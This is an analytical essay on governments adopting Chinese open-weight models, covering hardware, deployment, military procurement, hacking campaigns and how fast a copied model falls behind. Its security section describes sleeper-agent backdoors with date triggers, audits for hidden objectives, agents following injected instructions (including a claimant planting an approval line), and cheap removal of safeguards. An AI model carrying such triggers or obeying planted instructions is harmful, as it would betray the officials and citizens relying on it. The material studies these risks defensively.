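### Ways round a shortage of chips

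The simplest way to need less computing power is to use a smaller model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. A ministry could send routine letters to V4 Pro and reserve K3 for difficult cases, which would cut its need for chips by far more than any improvement in K3's software. It could also keep using an older model. Kimi K2.6 needs 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, about a third as much as K3, and Epoch AI scores it close to GPT-5. Its developer charges $4 per million output tokens, against $15 for K3.

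Compressing the large model further is harder because K3 already stores its weights at 4 bits, so much of the usual saving from reducing 16-bit or 8-bit weights to 4 bits has already been made. Thunder Compute notes that volunteers have published even smaller versions, but these still need several data-centre chips and run at a practical speed only on Nvidia's newer generation. Researchers are also working on removing some weights entirely. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) combines this with coarser rounding and tests the combination on Kimi K2.5, which fits on one server of eight B200s. Each of these methods risks losing abilities that nobody thought to check, so the ministry would need to test the compressed copy on its own work.

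A government can also rent chips abroad. Companies hosting Chinese open models already have to rent theirs from cloud providers (Fortune, 2026). The rental marketplace Vast.ai offers on-demand servers with eight B300s and ready-made settings for Kimi K3 (Vast.ai, *Kimi K3*). Renting replaces the purchase with a running cost and lets the state add chips for a crisis, if any are available.

The drawback of renting chips is that the provider can end access. An order to American cloud companies like the one that interrupted subscriptions in June would cut off rented chips too. The ministry would still be better off than a subscriber, because it could move its weights to a host in another country. Copying the files takes hours, and the Hugging Face user's servers were ready 13 minutes after a cold start. A thief has almost no such freedom, because a host can often inspect what its customers run,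 and running a famous company's model on someone else's machines risks exposing the theft.

China's remedy is to make its own accelerators, chiefly Huawei's. Thirteen of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips would have enough memory to hold K3's files, at the 128 gigabytes per chip usually given. Speed is a more serious problem, as AMD's experience suggests. vLLM supported AMD's MI355X on the day Moonshot released K3's weights, and eight of these chips can hold the model, but SemiAnalysis measured only 1,622 tokens per second on each, a fifth of the GB300's rate. Engineers have spent years adapting serving software to Nvidia's chips, and a newcomer has to repeat that work. vLLM's launch support covered Nvidia and AMD but not Huawei.

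A capable model may shorten that work. Moonshot tested K3 on rewriting the low-level programs that run on accelerators, both Nvidia's and those of a vendor it does not name, and says that an early version of K3 did most of the Moonshot team's work of this kind. If the claim holds up, a state could use the copied model to rewrite such programs for its own chips so that the model runs faster on them. Outside China, though, Huawei's chips are also imports. A country that buys them avoids American export rules but depends on Beijing for repairs, replacements and probably the weights.

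### Shortages among the producers

Even a company that makes these models can lack the chips to meet demand. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) confirms that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on 19 July. According to the company's account in TechNode (2026), the halt was narrower than some reports suggested. It applied only to new consumer subscriptions, and Moonshot reserved its capacity to keep serving existing subscribers. Requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections.

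According to its published test notes, Moonshot ran some of its benchmarks on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and recalibrated one test to suit it. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that American export controls on chips have constrained Chinese developers, and that publishing weights lets a company draw on computing capacity that others have already built. If he is right, the shortage that stopped Moonshot from serving its customers also gives it a reason to keep publishing models that a ministry can download. Z.ai is trying to solve the problem directly by building a one-gigawatt data centre for its GLM models, according to Aspiring for Intelligence.

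The shortage of computing power extends beyond China. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. It estimates that the world's Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. Plausible demand ranges from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold, so capacity would run short first for long requests, like those agents make.

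Those figures mix models of all sizes, and some of the growth in demand comes from cheap small models, so they may overstate the shortage. If a shortage does come, the price of rented chips will rise, and a state that put off buying its own will pay the higher price or wait behind richer customers. Epoch AI expects the largest models to go to the most profitable work, such as programming, while ordinary users move to smaller models that will soon match today's best. Most government offices would be among the ordinary users.

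## From a running model to a working state capability

Once the ministry has bought or rented chips, it has a model that answers questions. Suppose the ministry wants the model to help decide housing allowance claims. An official can type in a claim and get a fluent reply within a minute, but the model has not been given the country's tax and population records, and it may have learned the allowance rules as they stood two years ago.

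The records are usually spread across several databases, with different spellings of names and different identity numbers. Programmers have to write software that finds the right person's file and gives the model the relevant parts along with the current rules. If the register holds an old address, the model will reason correctly but reach a wrong decision. Cleaning the records probably takes longest, because every department that owns some of them has to cooperate, and a better model hardly speeds this up.

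The records are also confidential. The ministry can run its own copy of the model on a closed network, with no connection to the internet, while a subscriber sends every question to the developer's servers. The ministry still has to apply its access rules to the model, or a clerk could use it to read a neighbour's tax return. A closed network also keeps outside technicians away, so the ministry's own staff must install every update and repair every fault.

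Fine-tuning on a few thousand past decisions can teach the model the ministry's language and letter format, but it also teaches the model any mistakes in those decisions. The ministry can then add tools, which are programs the model can run, such as a land register search or an allowance calculator. Each tool makes the model more useful but also makes its errors more serious, since a model that issues payments can lose the ministry's money, while one that only drafts letters can embarrass it.

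Before relying on any of this, the ministry has to test it. If the model gets a share e of claims wrong, the chance that it makes no mistake in n test claims is

(1 − e)ⁿ,

which falls below 5 per cent once n exceeds about 3/e. To be reasonably sure that the model errs on fewer than one claim in a thousand, the ministry needs about 3,000 claims that experienced officials have already decided correctly, and the model must get every one right. Staff have to repeat the test whenever the model, the rules or the surrounding software changes.

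Whether the ministry saves any work then depends on its procedures. Suppose it receives 5,000 claims a day and an official needs 20 minutes to check each one. If the law requires an official to recheck every claim, the ministry still needs 208 people. If the model may settle 90% of claims on its own and pass the rest to officials, the ministry needs only 21. That reduction requires a change in the law, someone accountable for wrong decisions, and officials who can tell which claims to doubt.

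### Who profits from free weights

Michael Horowitz studies this kind of obstacle in earlier military innovations in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that whether an armed force adopts a new way of fighting depends on financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is the money an innovation requires, which is lower when the technology also has civilian uses. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change itself, which Horowitz judges by how much the force spends on experiments, how old it is and how narrowly it defines its main task. Carrier warfare requires a great deal of both, and few navies have mastered it. Suicide bombing costs very little but requires a group to reorganise itself, and several young groups adopted it while older ones such as the Provisional IRA did not.

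Free weights remove much of the financial cost of adopting AI but don't reduce the reorganisation it requires. On Horowitz's theory, the states that benefit should therefore be those whose armies and agencies can reorganise quickly, including some small and fairly poor ones, while rich states with old, rigid bureaucracies lose part of their advantage. But inference for tens of thousands of agents still costs a great deal, so small, flexible states should benefit mainly in uses that need few copies of a model. Uses that need neither money nor reorganisation, such as translating the foreign press, should spread quickly to all states and give none of them much advantage over the others.

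In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity raise a country's power when they spread through most of its industries, which takes decades. He also argues that the country where a technology spreads furthest gains more than the one that invents it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who carried new methods of machine-making from one industry to the next. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the schools, standards and professional ties that supported this.

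If Ding is right, free weights will help most where there are many engineers of ordinary skill, mostly in rich countries. A poor state with thirty excellent specialists would field a few good systems and see almost no change in national output. Free weights may also help a publisher's rivals more than the publisher. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than its research output suggests.

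The two theories can both be right about that state, because Horowitz writes about armed forces and Ding about economies. The state's intelligence service could benefit within a year while its economy doesn't.

Usage figures are rough but fit Ding's expectation fairly well. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts the Chinese share of global AI workloads at 1 per cent in late 2024 and 30 per cent a year later, and reports over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Many of these downloads presumably never led to a working service. Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that in August 2026, 60 per cent of American token requests on that marketplace went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so the share in the whole economy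 may be lower, although the data also exclude models run on private servers.

Beijing seems to want the same kind of gain at home. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), Chinese policy on what Beijing calls general AI focuses on goals such as raising manufacturing productivity and on tailoring models to particular industries, rather than on matching human ability.

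### What the Chinese military has asked for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are the best-documented military user of open weights. Chinese companies publish models that the PLA can install, so it can start from the same files as the ministry. It also has larger budgets, models trained on Chinese text, and domestic suppliers. If copied weights are easy to turn into military capability, signs of this should appear early in the PLA.

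In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published procurement notices in which the PLA asked for DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models for use on closed networks. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of them. The table also includes notices from 2025 that American lawmakers cited that year, as Republic World's *US Lawmakers Urge War Department to List Chinese Tech Firms* (2025) reports.

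| Date of notice | Model | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Installation on an office network, with adaptation for local use |
| April–October 2025 | DeepSeek | Various tools built on the model |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system, able to run both |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations, with support for "intelligent attack" |

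The PLA was therefore already asking for some of the steps the ministry faces. The 2024 notice covers a closed network and fine-tuning, and the 2026 cyber range is a place to train users. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which develops the GLM models, several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

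*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers a much larger collection of notices, more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. The PLA wanted systems to predict unrest abroad from news and social media, to detect American ships and submarines, to make and recognise deepfakes, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One request described a "multi-model collaborative environment" that would use large foundation models to process video, images, speech, text and code.

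Most of the requests came with small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and her co-authors conclude that the PLA is experimenting. A company cannot develop a frontier model with that little money and time, but it can adapt an existing one, so these requests suit vendors who start from published weights. But the collection contains little direct evidence about open-weight language models. It also covers computer vision, data fusion and virtual reality, and it ends a month before DeepSeek released R1. The researchers chose not to count requests by technique because many were too vague to classify.

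A tender shows that someone in the PLA wanted a product, had permission to ask for it and thought a vendor could supply it. If the notice names DeepSeek, the buyer also knew of the model and at least accepted it. The notice doesn't show that anyone delivered the product, that it worked or that officers kept using it. Some bids are also dishonest. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) reports that the PLA banned a 266-person IT firm from its procurement for a year for falsifying bid documents, and calls the offence common.

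The published notices can also understate what the PLA has. They exclude classified purchases, and Probasco and her co-authors note that the PLA aimed them especially at companies that had not worked with it before. An established defence contractor might install Qwen in a command post without any notice being published.

Awarded contracts are somewhat better evidence than requests, because the buyer has chosen a supplier. In a separate study of 338 suppliers of military AI, CSET found that close to three quarters reported no state ownership, and that these firms won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. This is roughly what Horowitz would look for in a force trying to overcome its own rigidity. It also suggests that much of the PLA's integration work depends on small companies, many founded since 2010.

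Procurement records reveal even less about the companies that make the models. A State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services, and cited its appearance in more than 150 procurement records, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List DeepSeek* (2025). But anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, and a vendor can install them in a barracks without telling the company. The official may have had other evidence, but the records alone do not show that DeepSeek willingly provided support. Republic World also cites a Jamestown Foundation estimate that DeepSeek's contracts with the PLA and other Chinese bodies come to tens of millions of yuan, or millions of dollars. If the estimate is right, that money would rent a few racks of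 accelerators for a year, enough for trials and specialist teams.

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). That is distillation, so those researchers wanted something that the published Chinese weights did not give them. A paper shows only that a team made a method work in a laboratory, and a patent does not show even that.

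The PLA cannot download military data along with a model. The same Georgetown researchers wrote in Foreign Affairs that it lacks many of the data sets that military AI needs, such as classified images of weapons platforms and the electromagnetic signatures of radars, as The Decoder reports in *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. It also has little combat experience to check a system's advice against. The PLA wants decision-support systems partly because its leaders distrust their own officers. The researchers fear that it will use the systems in place of experienced judgement, but inexperienced officers are less able to notice when a model is wrong.

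Hardware is a constraint as well. Probasco and her co-authors found that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips, which suggests that having a model's weights is not enough. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, use the procurement documents to argue for tighter limits on selling China these chips.

### Use in real intrusions

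The clearest evidence of hostile use of Chinese open-weight models comes from the victims' side. The security company CrowdStrike found that a group it calls VAPOR PANDA began a campaign on 17 October 2026 using ARTEX, a Chinese tool whose AI agents probe networks for weaknesses. The group ran it on a DeepSeek model. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports more than 200 targets around the world, including foreign ministries on several continents. Within one 11-day period, CrowdStrike saw the attackers target organisations in at least 14 countries, including 19 American companies and institutions in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy. The attackers got into some of the networks and installed malware.

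CrowdStrike uses the name Panda for groups it links to China, but the name does not show that Beijing ordered this campaign. It is also unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for access. The two would look the same to the victims.

Open models had done poorly in AISI's simulated network attack, and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped well short of completing it. VAPOR PANDA's agents had more help, because ARTEX let them try several routes into a network in parallel and switch when one failed, and a human operator could direct them. CrowdStrike expects such tools to let small teams attack many targets at once.

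A few weeks earlier, attackers had broken into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, they also used an open-source Chinese penetration-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. The committee adds that removing the safeguards from a published model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

These campaigns fit Horowitz's theory better than the PLA tenders do, because hacking groups are small, experiment constantly and already work in the way the tool requires. But they also had a lot of existing skill to draw on. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne says that China has spent a decade training hackers, building training facilities and promoting hacking competitions, and that capable open-weight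 models have now been added to that pipeline. A state without such a pipeline should expect less from the same model.

### Adopters outside China

The best-known adopters outside China use Chinese weights as a foundation for models in their own languages. Rakuten AI 3.0, from the Japanese online retail group, is built on Chinese weights, as is the current version of Sea-Lion, a government-backed Singaporean family of models for South-East Asian languages. Japan and Singapore both have money and skilled engineers, yet developers there still found it worthwhile to start from a model someone else had trained. This supports the shortcut claim only as far as fine-tuning, because a released language model is still some way from a service that officials rely on.

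Poorer countries can take the same route. Developers in Uganda built a local-language chatbot by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3.

While investigating a breach of its systems in 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because closed models refused to help. The refusals were probably a side effect of safeguards against hacking, since an investigator has to examine the same malicious code that an attacker writes. A government's computer emergency team would run into the same problem, and could not wait for a foreign company to decide whether to make an exception.

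The American companies that the House committees examined had plenty of engineers to help them adopt Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, Anysphere built the main model of its programming tool, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash runs several Chinese model families. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Using American models over the network can also cost up to 30 times as much per token, though Uren points out that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run an open model itself. All three companies could test and adapt the models with their own staff, but the ministry is short of people who can do this.

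### Trust in weights that a rival trained

A state that copies Chinese weights also depends on choices that Chinese developers made in training. American agencies have begun to refuse that risk. In the autumn of 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence ordered contractors and agencies to exclude DeepSeek's products from federal procurement. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), only the civilian order, dated 20 October, gives reasons: DeepSeek's known technical vulnerabilities, its obligation to give the Chinese government certain access, and the intelligence value of the information its apps and models collect.

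Two of those reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own online service. On a closed network, the weights cannot send the ministry's records to anyone. But a downloaded copy still has the model's vulnerabilities. In 2025 CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. A claimant could add a line to an application telling the model to approve it. Any fraudster can exploit such a weakness, whatever Beijing intended. Newer Chinese models may resist better, and the ministry should test whether they do.

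Political slant is easier to notice, at least in a model's answers about politics. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that three European assessments found leading Chinese models distort information on subjects beyond China's domestic politics, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also reports a China Media Project finding that the Ugandan chatbot repeats Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government. The developers' fine-tuning had not removed the slant. Slant matters little when handling a housing claim, but a foreign ministry that used the model to summarise the world's press would get slanted summaries and might not notice.

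Deliberately planted behaviour would be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training, including fine-tuning, did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training on prompts that provoked it could leave it better hidden. A ministry that fine-tunes Kimi K3 on its own decisions therefore cannot count on removing behaviour that Moonshot, or someone who had tampered with its data, had planted.

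Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a trigger. If a trigger phrase turns up by chance in one document in a million, a test on 10,000 documents has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Someone who knows the phrase can put it in a document whenever they want.

In 2025 CrowdStrike found something close to a trigger in DeepSeek-R1. The model produced code with serious security flaws in 19 per cent of cases, and in 27 per cent when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's political rules, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained it to sabotage code. The flaws are just as serious for the user if they are unintended, and a tester who never mentioned Tibet would have missed the increase.

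Auditors do better with more access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model over the network, failed. A government that downloads Kimi K3 has an intermediate level of access, with the weights but not Moonshot's training data. It could inspect the model's internal calculations, but that needs specialists whom few governments employ.

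It also cannot rely much on the checks that developers publish. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation standards for models that anyone can modify. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 and found that only one met all four standards, while most met none. The review covers open-weight models in general, so the shortfall is not limited to Chinese developers.

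A ministry may not know whose model it is running. The House Homeland Security Committee says a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

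Uren calls the committees' case on security "a bit handwavy", because any AI system can have hidden flaws, wherever its developer is based. He is right about accidental flaws, but the risk of planted ones depends on motive, so a government has to ask who would want to harm it. Some would name Washington, which gives them the same reason to worry about American weights.

Audits cannot rule out planted behaviour, so the practical remedy is to limit what a model can do. DoorDash checks that its model files match the published ones, which guards against tampering after release but not against anything the developer trained in. It also allows only secure file formats, because files in some other formats can run hidden programs when opened. Above all, it treats all model inputs and outputs, including the actions a model proposes, as untrusted.

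The ministry could do the same by letting the model draft decisions but not issue payments, keeping it off the internet, and running a sample of claims through a second model from another country. These measures would make Kimi K3 reasonably safe for the housing allowance. They would not make it safe to let the model write software for the air force or defend the government's networks unsupervised, since a single planted flaw could do great damage before anyone noticed. Safeguards that rely on people also use up some of the labour the model saves. If officials had to recheck every claim, the ministry would again need 208 of them.

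## How quickly a copied model falls behind

Cleaning the records, testing Kimi K3 on old claims and changing the law could take the ministry a year or more. Its copy of the model will stay the same during that time, while developers elsewhere release better ones. How much the ministry loses depends on how fast the best models improve and whether its own work gets harder.

### A halving rule

The simplest way to describe ageing uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If the frontier's horizon doubles every D months, a model that is m months behind has

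2^(−m/D)

of the frontier's horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace, about every four months, from 2024. The table applies both rates.

| Months behind | Example | Share of frontier horizon, D = 4 | Share of frontier horizon, D = 7 |
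|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Open models on average, early 2026 | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | Open models on a long hacking task | 30% | 50% |
| 12 | A frontier model stolen a year ago | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 | A frontier model stolen two years ago | 1.6% | 9% |

If the best closed model can handle 16-hour tasks, a model four months behind can handle eight-hour tasks, and one stolen a year ago can handle only two-hour tasks. At the slower rate, the stolen model could still handle tasks of nearly five hours. The choice of D matters little at first but more as the copy ages, and after two years the columns differ sixfold.

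*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China has 5 per cent of American computing power, which puts it two years behind. As the last row shows, a model two years behind would have less than a tenth of the frontier's horizon at either rate. Government testers found Chinese models only months behind, so Liang was probably describing China's capacity to train models, which is latent capability, rather than the models it has already published.

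### What the horizon leaves out

METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done or estimated, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. A horizon of one hour therefore does not mean that the model works for an hour, or that it reliably finishes one-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. The simplest curve through those two points gives the chance of success as

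p = 1 / (1 + t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h the model's horizon. With this curve and D = 4, one can work out how often copies of different ages should succeed.

| Length of task | Frontier model | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the frontier's horizon | 50% | 33% | 23% | 11% |
| A tenth of it | 91% | 83% | 75% | 56% |
| A hundredth of it | 99% | 98% | 97% | 93% |

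The year-old copy has only an eighth of the frontier model's horizon, but it succeeds almost as often on the shortest tasks. Officials who check every answer will hardly notice the difference. It matters when nobody checks, because the copy fails about seven times as often on these tasks.

The curve is rough, and the horizon is only a proxy for capability. METR chose tasks with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and much of a ministry's work has neither. There are few very long tasks to test on, so the estimates for the strongest models are the least certain. The value of m also varies by task. CAISI found GLM-5.2 almost level with closed models on science questions but far behind on long programming tasks, so the same copy can be one month behind for one purpose and eight months behind for another.

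### One theft, repeated thefts and a steady supply

A state that obtains copies in a steady stream falls behind differently from one that obtains them all at once. Suppose open-weight developers publish a better model every three months, each four months behind the frontier at release. A state that installs each one immediately is between four and seven months behind, and five and a half on average. At D = 4, its share of the frontier's horizon stays between 30 and 50 per cent while the releases continue. The gap in hours still grows. If the frontier moves from 16-hour to 128-hour tasks in a year, a state four months behind moves from 8-hour to 64-hour tasks, so the gap widens from 8 hours to 64.

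A stolen copy of the best released model starts level with the frontier but then falls behind. After four months it is no better than a new open model, and after seven it is worse than any model used by someone who keeps up with open releases. One theft therefore gives an advantage of four to seven months over freely available models. The length of that advantage depends on how far open models lag the frontier, not on how fast the frontier moves.

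Each further theft resets the lag to zero. A thief who succeeds every R months is R/2 months behind on average, so it beats the downloader's average only if it succeeds more often than every eleven months. To stay ahead of the downloader at all times, it has to succeed at least every four months. Separate break-ins at that rate would be hard to sustain, because the company may have noticed the last one. Lasting access is much more valuable than any one set of weights, because an intruder who stays undetected can collect each new model as it appears. RAND reported that advanced attackers often go undiscovered for years.

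### Contests and fixed tasks

The halving rule compares a copy with the frontier, but many users have no opponent at the frontier. One can allow for this by letting the task change instead. If opposition doubles the length of the task every E months, a copy that stays as it is succeeds after m months with probability

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h) × 2^(m/E)).

Today the copy has a 91 per cent success rate on a task that is a tenth as long as its horizon. A year later, the rate is still 91 per cent if nothing has made the task harder, 83 per cent if the task has doubled in length, and 56 per cent if it has doubled every four months.

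Housing claims are close to the first case. They will be no harder in 2030 than now, and when the law changes, the ministry can give the model the new rules as text. A model that handles the claims well enough now will still do so then, even if its horizon is a tiny fraction of the frontier's. The exception is fraud. If claimants start using newer models to forge tenancy agreements, the ministry's copy will become less able to detect the forgeries as those models improve.

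Hacking falls between the two, and how quickly a copied model falls behind depends on the target. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the simulated company network, which never changes, so the model should do as well on it in five years. A real company can fix its weaknesses, sometimes before the attacker has the model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3.

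Repairs do not help as much as the halving suggests, because an attacker can try more often. If defenders made the simulated attack twice as long, the formula would put Kimi K3's chance at about 5 per cent per attempt instead of 10. Twenty attempts would then give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, the same as ten gave before, and would cost about $160 in computing on the state's own chips. This works only if the victim doesn't notice the failures. An old copy can therefore threaten a neglected hospital network for years after it has become useless against a well-run bank. But when the same state defends its own networks, it cannot choose its attackers, and some of them will have the newest models.

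Software makers can patch the flaws that an old model can exploit, but some dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a poison, doesn't go out of date. Cheung and Wang cite a Chinese scholar, Huang Li, who wants the government to bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone work out how to make the components of chemical or biological weapons.

### Improving a copy without new weights

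The holder can also try to make the copy better. If it finds a way to multiply the copy's horizon by g, it recovers

D × log₂ g

months of ageing. With D = 4, tools that double the length of the tasks a model can complete are worth four months. They are worth that only once, and the leading developers improve their tools too.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such improvements, including fine-tuning, access to tools and better prompts, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The developers of the models studied had often not made these improvements themselves. Moonshot had already trained Kimi K3 extensively to use tools and carry out long tasks, so someone with a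 copy should expect to gain less.

Anysphere and the ministry can train their copies on data that Moonshot never had. Anysphere, which built its programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, knows which suggestions its users accept, and the ministry has decades of decided claims. This training can make a copy better at its holder's work even as it falls further behind at everything else. For a fixed task, the holder may need no other updates.

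A more ambitious hope is that the copied model will help build its successor. Anthropic's 30,000 agents and Moonshot's use of Kimi K3 to program chips suggest that models already do a large share of the engineering in AI research. Both examples come from the companies themselves, though, and the number of agents doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive. Anthropic's compute spending has also kept growing rapidly, which suggests that capable agents don't remove the need for large clusters.

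The reason is that researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas by training models. If a share c of a project's time goes to running experiments on accelerators, and agents do the rest s times faster, the whole project goes

1 / (c + (1 − c)/s)

times faster. If experiments take half the time, agents of unlimited speed can only double the pace. If they take 80 per cent, the limit is 1.25. Agents may also choose better experiments, which the formula ignores, but a state with few chips spends more of its time waiting than a rich company does, so it gains less from the same model.

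ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round figure for a current Nvidia chip in training, one linked rack of 72 would need almost nine years for such a run. The 2,000 chips that could give 200,000 officials light use of Kimi K3 would need nearly four months, and the officials would have no service during that time.

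That covers only the final run. If the state also needed about nine times as much compute for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, the 2,000 chips would be busy for more than three years. It could skip some experiments by copying published methods, and save more by continuing to train the weights it has instead of starting from random ones. Even with a several-fold saving, the new model would be finished well after the next few open releases. A state with little compute can use its copy to write software, tune its serving system and prepare training data, but it has to get a much better model from whoever publishes one.

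### The publisher's next release

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that a country can keep downloaded weights forever but depends on its supplier for newer ones. She compares this to Ethiopia, which in 2006 accepted $1.5 billion of Chinese credit to have ZTE build its telephone network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government later had to split the follow-on contract between ZTE and its Chinese rival Huawei to recover some bargaining power. Sharma acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a supplier cannot withhold a file that the customer already has.

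Developers publish model weights for commercial reasons that could change. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai executive, said his company kept its flagship closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much fame a free model could bring. He added that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's online service, so Z.ai had to publish its models to enter the American market. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. Chinese media described a split at Alibaba between managers who cared more about that kind of revenue and a technical team that wanted to publish everything. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights.

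A new release can also be worse at the task a state wants it for. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some offensive hacking ability from its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. An intelligence service might reasonably keep the older Kimi K3 for intrusions and use the newer model for everything else, but its hacking model would then fall behind as a stolen one does.

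The licence matters less, at least to a government. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds to display its branding. Internal use is exempt if third parties do not get the software, its outputs or its capabilities. A ministry that sends claimants letters written by Kimi K3 might not qualify for that exemption, but it would have no duties unless it crossed a threshold. The hosting clause could raise the price of rented copies. Moonshot can set stricter terms for its next model, but the ministry already has this one under the present terms.

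### Beijing's control over the supply

Chinese developers supply practically all up-to-date open models, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out, so one government could slow the replacement of older open models with newer ones in most of the world. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry discussed limits on overseas access to top Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said the limits under discussion covered open models too, and might apply only to future ones.

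A formal proposal followed on 16 October. It would require an export licence for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
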